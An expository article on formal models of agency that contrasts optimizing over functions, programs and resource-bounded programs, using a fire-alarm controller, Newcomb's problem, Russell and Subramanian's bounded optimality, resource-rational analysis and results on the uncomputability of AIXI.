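# Optimizing over functions versus over programs in formal models of agency

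## Functions, programs and programs with limited resources

A formal model of agency is a mathematical description of something that receives observations and picks actions to achieve a goal. Economists use such models for firms and consumers, computer scientists for robots and game-playing software, and philosophers for the question of what it is rational to do. Each model involves optimizing over the behaviours available to the agent, so it has to specify what those behaviours are. Some models let the agent, or its designer, choose any function from observations to actions, however hard it would be to compute. Others require the choice to be a program, a finite text that a machine can run. A stricter option allows only programs that fit within a given length, running time and memory. The three options often lead to the same behaviour, but when they don't, the choice between them affects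 which behaviour counts as best and whether anything can achieve it.

### A fire alarm with 256 policies

Take a fire-alarm controller with inputs from three smoke detectors, A, B and C. Each detector reports 1 for smoke or 0 for no smoke, and the controller then sounds the alarm or stays silent. The detectors can report in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. For each of these the controller has two possible actions, so it could follow any of 2^8 = 256 complete rules. Majority voting is one of them:

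| A | B | C | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | sound |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | sound |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | sound |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | sound |

A rule of this kind is a policy. It specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations, including those that never occur, or "under all contingencies", as the chapter *Sequential Decisions* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* puts it. Here a history is one reading of the three detectors. If the controller had to act after each detector in turn, a policy would need an entry for each of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, and there would be 2^14 = 16,384 policies. A model's policy space is the set of policies over which it optimizes.

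The table is a lookup table: it pairs every input with an output and gives no hint of how to get from one to the other. Two programs that would do the job are:

- COUNT: add up the three reports. Sound the alarm if the total is 2 or more.
- TIE-BREAK: compare A with B. If they agree, follow them. If they differ, follow C.

COUNT and TIE-BREAK give the same action in all eight rows, but COUNT always reads all three detectors, while TIE-BREAK reads C only when A and B disagree. Another program could store the eight rows and look up the right one.

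Mathematicians use the word "function" for both a table of inputs and outputs and a rule for getting the output from the input. On the extensional view, now standard in set theory, a function is a set of input-output pairs, and two functions are identical if they assign the same values to the same inputs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains. On the intensional view, a function is a rule, so "add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1" may count as different functions although their values never differ. (Philosophers of language use "intensional" in another sense, in which those two rules would be the same, and call distinctions between such rules "hyperintensional".) According to *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Dirichlet proposed the extensional definition in 1829, and mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful until about 1870. Models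 of agency need both notions, and the table is usually called a "function" and the rule a "program".

F(p) denotes the function that a program p computes, which one finds by running p on every possible input. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use the same map from programs to functions in their definition of an agent. They write Agent(l, M) for the function that a program l produces on a machine M, and call that function "an entirely abstract entity", unlike the program that implements it. The map is many-to-one. F(COUNT) and F(TIE-BREAK) are the same function, and one can make any number of other programs that compute it by adding instructions that do nothing.

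### Programs that never answer, and answers that come too late

Some programs give no output for some rows of their table. For example, a program WAIT compares A with B, follows them if they agree, and otherwise repeats the comparison. If the reports don't change, WAIT loops forever on the four of the eight rows where A and B disagree. A programmer can easily see this fault, but no mechanical method can find every fault of this kind. Proving this requires an exact definition of a mechanical method.

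Alan Turing introduced the Turing machine in 1936–7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step the machine scans one square. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The machine's program is a finite list of instructions specifying these actions, and four instructions are enough to print 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Turing also constructed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other Turing machine from its tape and simulates it. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can.

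The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Suppose a program CHECK could do this. Then somebody could write a program CONTRARY that takes the text of a program p and uses CHECK to find out whether p halts when given its own text. CONTRARY loops for ever if p halts, and halts if p loops. Given its own text, CONTRARY would therefore halt if and only if it looped for ever. That is impossible, so CHECK can't exist.

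Some policies therefore have no program. One example involves a machine that is given the text of a program and an input for it, and must press the left button if the program halts on that input or the right button if it runs forever. Every observation has exactly one correct button, so the correct policy is a function, but no computer program can carry it out. The fire alarm does not have this problem because it has only eight possible observations. When the number of possible observations is finite, every function has at least one program, because a program can store the lookup table.

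Having a program isn't enough either. A function counts as computable if some Turing machine would eventually produce its values, however long that took and however much tape it used up, and there are computable functions that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long over it. Their definitions handle lateness in a neat way. The agent function specifies an action at every time step, and a program that is still working outputs a null action, so a slow program and a fast one with the same eventual answers implement different functions. An alarm that sounds correctly the morning after the fire has, in effect, followed the policy of staying silent. (Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if some program on the given machine produces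 it on time.)

The largest of the three policy spaces contains all functions from histories to actions, including uncomputable ones. The space of programs contains all finite texts in a fixed programming language. It represents only the computable functions, but it includes many programs for each of them, as well as programs like WAIT that produce an output for only some inputs. The space of resource-bounded programs contains only the programs that stay within a limit on length, running time or memory.

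### Expected utility

Models usually rank policies by expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of a policy is the average utility of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, with π for the policy and ω for a possible course of events, it is the sum of P(ω) × u(ω) over every ω in which the agent acts as π prescribes. For the alarm, suppose that a fire breaks out on one night in a hundred, that each detector is right nine times in ten independently of the others, that a missed fire has utility −1,000 and a false alarm −10, and that everything else has utility 0. Three such detectors have a correct majority 97.2% of the time. Majority voting therefore loses an average of 0.01 × 0.028 × 1,000 = 0.28 a night to missed fires and 0.99 × 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 to false alarms, so its expected utility is about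 −0.56 a night. Sounding the alarm on any single report scores −2.69, and waiting for all three scores −2.72. None of the 256 policies does better than majority voting, because the alarm is worth sounding only once the chance of fire exceeds 1 in 101, and that chance is 1 in 12 when two of the three detectors report a fire but 1 in 892 when only one does.

### Three kinds of decision problem

Decision problems also differ in which facts about the agent can affect the outcome, whichever space the agent chooses from. The alarm problem above is action-dependent because what happens on a given night depends on whether there is a fire and whether the alarm sounds, and on nothing else about the controller. Most textbook models have this form. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a man playing a video game. The game takes in button presses and puts out pixels, and how he decides which buttons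 to press makes no difference to it.

Adding an insurer makes the problem policy-dependent. Before installation, an inspector tests the controller on all eight inputs, and the insurer then charges a fee of 3 a night unless the controller sounds the alarm on every input where at least one detector reports smoke. The fee on a night when no detector reports smoke therefore depends on what the controller would have done if one had. With the fee included, majority voting falls to −3.56, and the policy that sounds the alarm on any report is now the best of the 256, at −2.69. This policy looks foolish at the moment of action. When only detector A reports smoke, silence has an expected utility of −1.12 and the alarm −9.99, and neither choice changes that night's fee.

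Driverless cars may face something similar. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that human drivers may cut in front of a type of car they know to be timid, so its journey times depend on its general way of driving as well as on what it does today. They model such cases with decision processes in which the rewards and the next state depend directly on the agent's policy, as well as on its action.

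Suppose a third kind of inspector reads the source code and charges the fee to any program that can act without reading detector C. He would charge TIE-BREAK but not COUNT, although the two compute the same function. A problem is code-dependent if two programs p and q with F(p) = F(q) can get different outcomes in it. Such programs have the same lookup table, so a model in which the agent chooses among functions can't represent a code-dependent problem.

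The best-known policy-dependent problem is Newcomb's problem, which *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced to philosophy. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is almost always right has already predicted your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

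| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever you choose, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the case as a conflict between two standard principles: preferring an option that does better in every state of the world, and maximizing expected utility.

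Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary action-dependent model is enough here if the predictor has a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. But if the agent may randomize and the predictor responds to the probabilities, the payoffs depend on the policy, even though there is only one decision to make. In their version, which has smaller stakes, an agent takes one box with probability q. Taking one box then pays 10q on average and taking both pays 5 + 10q, so for any fixed q it is better to take both. The policy's average payoff is 5 + 5q, which is highest at q = 1, when the agent always takes one box.

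*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) presents Newcomb's problem as a short program, Env, that takes the agent's policy as its input. Env runs the policy once to make the forecast and fill the boxes, runs it again to get the actual choice, and returns the money. The one-box policy yields $1,000,000 and the two-box policy yields $1,000. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause and recommends taking both boxes, corresponds to a different Env, in which an outside intervention overrides the second run without affecting the first. The post concludes that functional and causal decision theorists disagree about the environment more than about how to choose. This probably won't satisfy causal decision theorists, whose argument requires only that the boxes are already full or empty at the time of the choice, not that anyone can surprise the predictor,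 but the code does show what the payoff depends on. Although the post describes its method as a search over programs, a search over functions would find the same answer, because this Env only runs the policy and never inspects its text.

### When functions and programs have the same best value

That last observation holds generally under three conditions. First, only outputs matter, so the value V(p) of a program p equals W(F(p)), where W assigns a value to each function. Second, every function in the model has at least one program in the policy space. Third, running a program incurs no penalty or delay. If we ignore programs that fail to answer, every program has the same value as the function it computes, and every function has the same value as any program that computes it. The two sets of values are therefore identical and have the same maximum (or the same least upper bound, if nothing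 attains a maximum). The one difference is that the best function may be unique, while the best program never is. For the original fire alarm, COUNT and TIE-BREAK tie at −0.56 with every other program for majority voting.

Each later result about the choice of policy space comes from dropping one of these conditions. The alarm example illustrates two such cases. If an inspector reads the code, COUNT and TIE-BREAK get different scores, and W no longer exists. If the controller's memory has room only for the programs "always sound" and "always silent", the controller cannot use majority voting, and the best available score drops to −9.9.

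Penalizing computation makes a problem code-dependent, and it can also change which function is worth computing. Suppose each detector reading lowers the score by 2. COUNT makes three readings a night, and its score falls to −6.56. TIE-BREAK needs C only when A and B differ, which happens on 18% of nights, and scores −4.92. A crude program that reads only detector A and follows it scores −3.99. The best program therefore no longer computes majority voting, although majority voting is still the best function.

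## The best program a given machine can run

The fire-alarm controller with too little memory for majority voting had to use a worse policy. Russell and Subramanian base a general standard of rationality, bounded optimality, on this kind of limit. An agent meets the standard if its program does at least as well as any other program its machine could run.

### Choosing a program instead of a function

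In their construction, a machine M comes with a set L_M of all the programs it can run. At each time step M takes a program l, the program's internal state and the latest observation, does a limited amount of work, and puts out a new internal state and an action, which may be null. As before, Agent(l, M) is the function that l produces on M, and a function f is feasible if some program produces it:

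Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}

Let E be an environment, or a set of environments with a probability for each, and let V(f, E) be the expected utility of f in E. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E),

where "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E), where V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E).

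By that last equation, a program's value depends only on the function it produces, and nobody charges it separately for computing. The function already includes any loss from answering late. The two maxima can therefore differ for only one reason, which is that some functions have no program that runs on M in time. The best program may match f_opt but can never beat it. (The limit can also be on memory, as in Neyman's theorem on cooperation between players with few internal states.)

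Russell and Subramanian illustrate the gap between the best function, f_opt, and the best program with an ordinary personal computer playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. The function f_opt gives the moves that earn the most points on average within the time limit. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would lose on time, and they claim that no program on such a machine produces f_opt. A best program still exists. The machine has eight megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but because it is finite, at least one of the programs must have the highest expected score.

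In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls wanting a definition of intelligence that would "necessarily have a solution". On this view, one can ask only which configuration of an agent would do best on average across the decisions it will face, because it makes no sense to ask which action is rational if the agent can't calculate the answer.

### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

A much smaller machine, with three rules for choosing an action, illustrates the definition. Rule r1 takes 2 seconds, and its choice has an expected utility, or quality, of 0.2. Rule r2 takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and r3 takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. A program is a sequence of rules, which the machine runs in order. At the deadline, the machine takes the action from the highest-quality rule that has finished. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, with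 no advance warning, and the machine gets zero utility if no rule has finished.

Suppose the program is r1 followed by r2. The first rule finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between those times, which earns 0.2, and a 30% chance of falling later, which earns 0.5. The program's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running a better rule before a worse one never helps, so only seven programs are worth comparing:

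| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 | 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r2, r3 | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for best, and they don't all compute the same function. If the machine runs r1 first, it has an answer when the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, but when the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds, its answer is worse than the one r2 alone would give. With these numbers, the gain and the loss are both 0.06.

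An agent that got r3's answer instantly would score 0.7. The program scores 0.45 less because the machine takes time to run it, and no other program would make up the difference on that machine. A faster machine would make up some of it, and would also change which program is best. At twice the speed, r3 alone scores 0.455 and is one of the best programs, while r1 followed by r2 scores only 0.375. The perfectly rational function is the same for every machine.

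Russell and Subramanian distinguish bounded optimality from three other standards of rationality, and all four can be applied to this example:

| Standard | What it optimizes | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | the action at every instant, as if computing took no time | 0.70 |
| Calculative rationality | the answer that the computation eventually returns | 0.21 |
| Metalevel rationality | the deliberation behind each separate decision | 0.37 or 0.25 |
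| Bounded optimality | the program | 0.25 |

A calculatively rational agent runs r3 because r3 gives the best answer, but that answer usually comes too late. Metalevel rationality goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 proposed maximizing expected utility while accounting for deliberation costs. The table gives it two scores because the "best" deliberation can mean the best in hindsight or the best on average. In hindsight, the best is r1 when the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, r2 when it falls between 5 and 7, and r3 when it falls later. Choosing this way would average 0.37, but no program can do it without knowing the deadline in advance. The deliberation that is best on average scores 0.25, the same as bounded optimality. Metalevel rationality in this second sense agrees with bounded optimality whenever a designer is preparing an agent for a single decision in a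 single situation. In general the two differ, because choosing a deliberation also takes time. A chess program might spend longer working out the ideal set of positions to examine than examining them.

### The mail sorter

If the deadline is known, the best program is the best single rule that finishes in time. If each second subtracts a fixed amount from quality, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after the subtraction. At 0.05 a second, for example, the best rule is r3, which scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. Sequences can beat single rules only when the deadline is uncertain.

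Russell and Subramanian find the best sequence by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Adding a better rule to the end of a sequence raises its value by the improvement in quality times the probability that the deadline comes after the new rule finishes. For example, adding r2 to r1 contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09, raising the value from 0.16 to 0.25. The algorithm stores the best value for each possible last rule and finishing time, so it doesn't have to list every sequence. With 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, there are 2^40 sequences in order of quality, or about a trillion. The algorithm needs on the order of 40² × 820 steps, about 1.3 million, where 820 is the total running time of the rules in seconds.

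They tested this on a simulated mail sorter, which must read the zipcode on each letter and send it to a bin, or reject it, before the next letter arrives. The sorter could use 40 neural networks of different speeds. A network that ran for t seconds read the zipcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. Letters arrived at random intervals. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at around six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Running a quick network first gave the machine an answer to use if the next letter came early, so it rejected fewer letters. In another test, the average interval stayed at 20 seconds while the spread of intervals varied. More spread hardly affected the sequence's performance and widened its lead over the single network.

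The 7% depends on an accuracy curve that the researchers assumed, and the sequence is optimal only among fixed sequences. A program that first examined the handwriting and then chose a suitable network might do better, but this machine can't run one. The method also takes the rules and their qualities as given, although Russell and Subramanian show that agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the form of the correct rule, can approximate both well.

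### Nearly the best, on a faster machine

Since a change of speed can change the best program, exact bounded optimality is a fragile property. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian adapt that convention to agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

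V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E).

Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is a program's lowest value over the environments of that complexity, and kM is the machine M made k times faster (or given k times the memory). On complex enough problems, l on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original one. The definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing more time because these programs control their own running time. For a traditional problem, where only a correct solution has value and that value falls with the time taken, the asymptotically bounded-optimal programs are exactly the algorithms that are optimal in the usual sense.

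One program can have this property for a family of deadlines. The universal program runs the best program for a known deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing, runs r1, runs r1 again and then runs r3.

The repetition wastes time, but a machine four times as fast makes up for it. Suppose a rival on the original machine acts at time t, and let D be the first deadline in the doubling list that is no earlier than t. The program for D is at least as good as anything that finishes by t. To complete it at the original speed, the universal program needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + D seconds, which is less than 2D. D itself is less than 2t, or the previous deadline on the list would have been late enough. The total is therefore less than 4t, and a machine four times as fast finishes before t. (If the component programs are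 themselves only asymptotically optimal, the required speed-up is four times the largest of theirs.)

In the example, the universal program scores 0.55 on the faster machine, where it has r1's answer after 0.5 seconds and r3's after 2.75. On the original machine it scores only 0.16, while the best program scores 0.25, so a designer who can't change the machine still has good reason to tailor the program to the deadline. The universal program also needs a stopping condition, either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target quality set in advance.

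### Who finds the best program?

One objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program is harder than finding a good action. Searching 2^(2^26) chess programs for the best one is a far bigger task than finding a good move, and an agent with limited resources can't do it. To search efficiently, the agent would have to choose a search method, but that decision also takes resources, and so on without end. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses this regress and two responses. One is to weaken the requirements of rationality, and the other is to judge behaviour by the rationality of the process that produced it.

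Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the agent only has to run l_opt, while someone or something else finds it. The mail sorter's designer carries out the 1.3 million steps once, and the machine then uses the result on every letter. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, apply the same idea to psychology and treat the optimization as the theorist's tool, not as a process in the person's head. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good ways for people to make most decisions.

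Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, answer that this only shifts the difficulty to evolution. They define a task for evolution: given a set of situations, a measure of how good each action is in each situation, and a class of cognitive architectures with costs, find an architecture that performs well enough on average at an acceptable cost. They prove that this task is NP-hard for resource-rational architectures, so if P and NP differ, as is usually assumed, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Asking for "good enough" instead of "optimal" doesn't help, and they argue that random mutation and selection can't avoid the difficulty either. A classically rational architecture is easy to evolve, because a short program that checks every possible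 action is enough, but that program is far too slow to use.

This result is a strong objection to inferring that people must have nearly optimal programs because evolution has had so long to find them. It does not undermine the definition of bounded optimality, since a finite set of programs has a best member whether or not anything can find it. The proof also concerns the worst case over all possible environments, whereas evolution has taken place in only one world. Rich and colleagues suspect that this world is somehow "friendly", in that its tasks tend to be solvable, but they don't yet regard this as an explanation.

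Human designers have similar trouble once programs become more complicated than sequences of rules. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in larger program spaces, and think that designers will have to rely heavily on learning. Agent and designer are also no longer separate if an agent rewrites its own program. Russell and Subramanian leave that case open, but suggest that an agent without room for one lasting program would have to use short-term ones and replace them as they became obsolete.

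### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists also use bounded optimality to explain human thinking, usually under the name of resource-rational analysis. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book on the subject. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), AI alignment researchers have taken up the idea too, because the people an AI system should be aligned with have limited cognitive abilities.

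Lieder and Griffiths begin with a definition much like l_opt, with a brain in place of the machine. The resource-rational mind is the one that gives the highest expected utility over a lifetime, out of all the minds that the brain could support. Optimizing over a lifetime is impractical, so they divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic h for a single decision:

h* = argmax over h of E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used].

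The penalty for computation represents what the person could otherwise have done with the time and attention. Only behaviour matters in the lifetime version, but this version penalizes computation separately, so a program's score also depends on its code, as in the fire alarm example with a penalty for each detector reading.

A researcher using the method describes the problem that some mental ability solves, and makes assumptions about which operations the mind can perform and what resources each one uses. The researcher then derives the algorithm with the best trade-off between performance and resource use, compares its predictions with experiments, and revises the assumptions where the predictions fail. Some habits that seem lazy can be sensible by this standard. For example, taking the first option that is good enough is the best strategy in certain problems where getting information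 takes time or effort. But people aren't always optimal. In experiments where they judge which way most of a set of dots is moving, they gather more evidence before answering than would maximize their rate of reward.

Researchers can revise their assumptions about the resources each computation uses once they have seen the data, so a good final fit is weak evidence that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present the approach mainly as a way to generate precise models to test.

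The best algorithm may also look nothing like the ideal one. In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, Icard (2014) simulated agents that had to guess a hidden feature of a new object after seeing a series of others. The ideal method considers every way of sorting the objects into groups, and ten objects can be sorted in 115,975 ways. Some agents approximated this method with a "particle filter", which keeps a few randomly drawn groupings. A much simpler "reflex" agent used past frequencies for objects it had seen before and otherwise guessed at random. After seeing eight objects with five yes-or-no features each, the reflex agent was right 55.5% of the time, against 64.0% for a filter with ten groupings. After 30 objects with three features each, the scores were 65.4% and 66.2%. A correct guess was worth 1, so in the second case the reflex agent has the better program if the filter's extra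 computation lowers its payoff by more than 0.008 per guess. Icard did not measure that reduction, but counting is so much simpler that the reflex agent may well have the better program.

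## Universal agents with and without limits on computation

Bounded optimality assumes that the designer knows the environment, or at least the probability of each possible environment. A universal agent lacks that knowledge and should do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI models environments as programs, but its policy can be any function, including one that no program computes.

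### AIXI

Hutter built AIXI on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose a universal Turing machine receives random bits from coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Coin flips produce any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

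where ℓ(p) is the length of p. Strings with short programs are therefore more probable than strings that have only long ones. To predict the next bit, one compares M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1).

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a bound on the prior's errors in predicting a computable sequence. For each bit, let P be the probability that the prior assigned to the correct value just before it appeared. The sum of (1 − P)² over the whole sequence is at most about 0.35K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If K is 100, the correct bit can have a probability below one half at most 138 times, however long the sequence is.

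AIXI applies this to an agent that acts. In each cycle the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. An environment is a program q that reads the actions and outputs the observations and rewards. If V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p collects in environment q over the agent's lifetime, AIXI follows the policy

argmax over p of the sum over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q).

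As it goes along, it drops every environment program that disagrees with what it has observed.

Suppose a mixture contains two environments. The first has a 10-bit program, and its left lever always gives a reward of 1 while its right lever gives 0. The second has a 12-bit program, and the rewards are reversed. The weights 2^(−10) and 2^(−12) are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the environments have probabilities of 80% and 20%. With three pulls left, the best policy is to pull the left lever first and then keep pulling whichever lever gives 1. This policy earns a total of 3 in the first environment and 2 in the second, an average of 2.8. Starting with the right lever would average 2.2.

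For infinite lifetimes, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as any function from histories to actions, but requires environments to be lower semicomputable, which means that some program can approximate their probabilities from below. Hutter's 2003 paper writes policies as programs too. Restricting policies to programs makes a difference with an infinite lifetime, but not with a fixed finite one, because a program can then store the whole lookup table.

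### No program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal Turing machine determines its prior weights. They assume finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights on future rewards that are lower semicomputable and have a finite sum.

No program can compute AIXI's policy π. Suppose one did. Then another program could run π alongside the agent, give reward 0 as long as the agent did what π prescribes, and give reward 1 forever after the first departure. This environment has a program, so it has some positive weight in the mixture, say 0.001. An agent that follows π always receives 0, which is what this environment outputs, so the environment's weight never falls below 0.001. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, and eventually expects a future reward of less than 0.001 from following π. Departing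 from π would then have an expected value of at least 0.001, so π can't be the best policy.

(For finite lifetimes, where each separate policy does have a program, the theorem says that no single program can take the lifetime as its input and return the right policy.)

AIXI's class of environments excludes any world with a predictor that can report what AIXI would do after every history, because a program for that world would also compute AIXI, which is incomputable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) objects that assuming a computable environment rules out worlds containing other AIXIs. This is a case of the grain of truth problem, the problem of how several agents can each have a correct hypothesis about the others.

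Programs can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected discounted reward, measured from the start. A program can store AIXI's actions for the first N cycles in a table and do anything afterwards. It loses only rewards after cycle N, and their total weight shrinks to zero as N grows. The two policy spaces therefore have the same least upper bound, which a function attains but no program does. However, no general method will find these tables for a designer.

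### Degrees of uncomputability

Leike and Hutter measure how far AIXI is from being computable by asking which oracles would be enough to compute it. A level-1 oracle answers whether any ordinary program halts. A level-2 oracle answers the same question about programs that can consult a level-1 oracle, and so on. The table gives the level that is sufficient in each case, where "near-optimal" means within a fixed margin ε of the best value after every history:

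| Agent | Optimal policy | Near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, infinite lifetime, Hutter's original value | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, infinite lifetime, expected reward | 2 | 1 |

(The first row also requires a computable discount function.)

Level 1 is the same as limit computability, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the policy's right action, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, or it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

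Optimal policies need a higher level than near-optimal ones because of ties. If two actions have the same value, ever closer approximations of those values never show whether they are equal or one is slightly higher. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can pick either action. This allowed loss can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent gives up little.

The original definition of value causes a separate problem. An environment in AIXI's class may have some probability of ending, and the definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose action α gives reward 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives reward 0.01 and then zero reward forever. The agent chooses β. Leike and Hutter instead define value as ordinary expected reward, so the agent chooses α. Their change also makes near-optimal AIXI limit computable, which it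 is not under the original definition for at least some universal machines.

Limit computability is much weaker than computability. For some universal machines and some ε, an algorithm that computes an ε-optimal policy could be used to solve the halting problem.

### Learning to behave optimally

AIXI maximizes reward averaged over environments, which doesn't guarantee that it will do well in the one it is actually in. No agent can guarantee that from its first move. Hutter gives the example of two environments where the first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever. The good action in one is the bad action in the other, so every deterministic policy gets reward 0 forever in one of them.

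Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask only for good behaviour in the long run. At each moment they measure the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still available. (An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal.) A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of a class, and weakly so if the average gap over time does. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, they prove four results:

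- If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- If the discount function is computable, no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- If the reward at time k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- With geometric discounting, where the weight shrinks by a constant factor at each step, they construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1.

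The strong standard fails because it rules out long stretches of exploration. Suppose in one environment "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" has always given 0. In another environment that looks the same so far, pressing "down" for long enough unlocks a reward of 1 on every later press. A strongly optimal agent in the first environment can't keep testing for this, so it misses the reward in the second.

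Computable policies fail for a simpler reason. Given a program for π, one can write an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from π's and 0 otherwise. Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea to Shane Legg, who used it in 2006 to show that powerful predictors must be complex. Adding a few instructions to a predictor's program produces a program for a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one predicted. This new program is longer than the predictor by at most a constant c. So a computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must have at least n − c bits. This limit doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor because it isn't computable.

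How much this matters depends on the environment. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the troublesome environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world doesn't generally seem to be so adversarial. But they think an environment that contains another learning agent could lead to an arms race in complexity.

The policy for geometric discounting works through a list of all deterministic computable environments. It normally takes the best action for the first one that fits its history, but at step n it has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. By the millionth step it has spent fewer than 200 steps exploring on average. The bursts never stop and keep getting longer, so one eventually exposes any mistake in the agent's model that keeps reducing its reward. No program can carry out this policy, partly because no program can always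 find the first environment that fits. If the reward at step k is instead weighted by 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the value at time t lies beyond time 2t. The agent may then need to explore repeatedly, each time for as long as it has already been running, and the average gap no longer vanishes.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in computable stochastic environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) adds exploration to construct a limit computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in these environments, provided that the agent's planning horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also includes this result.

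### The choice of universal machine

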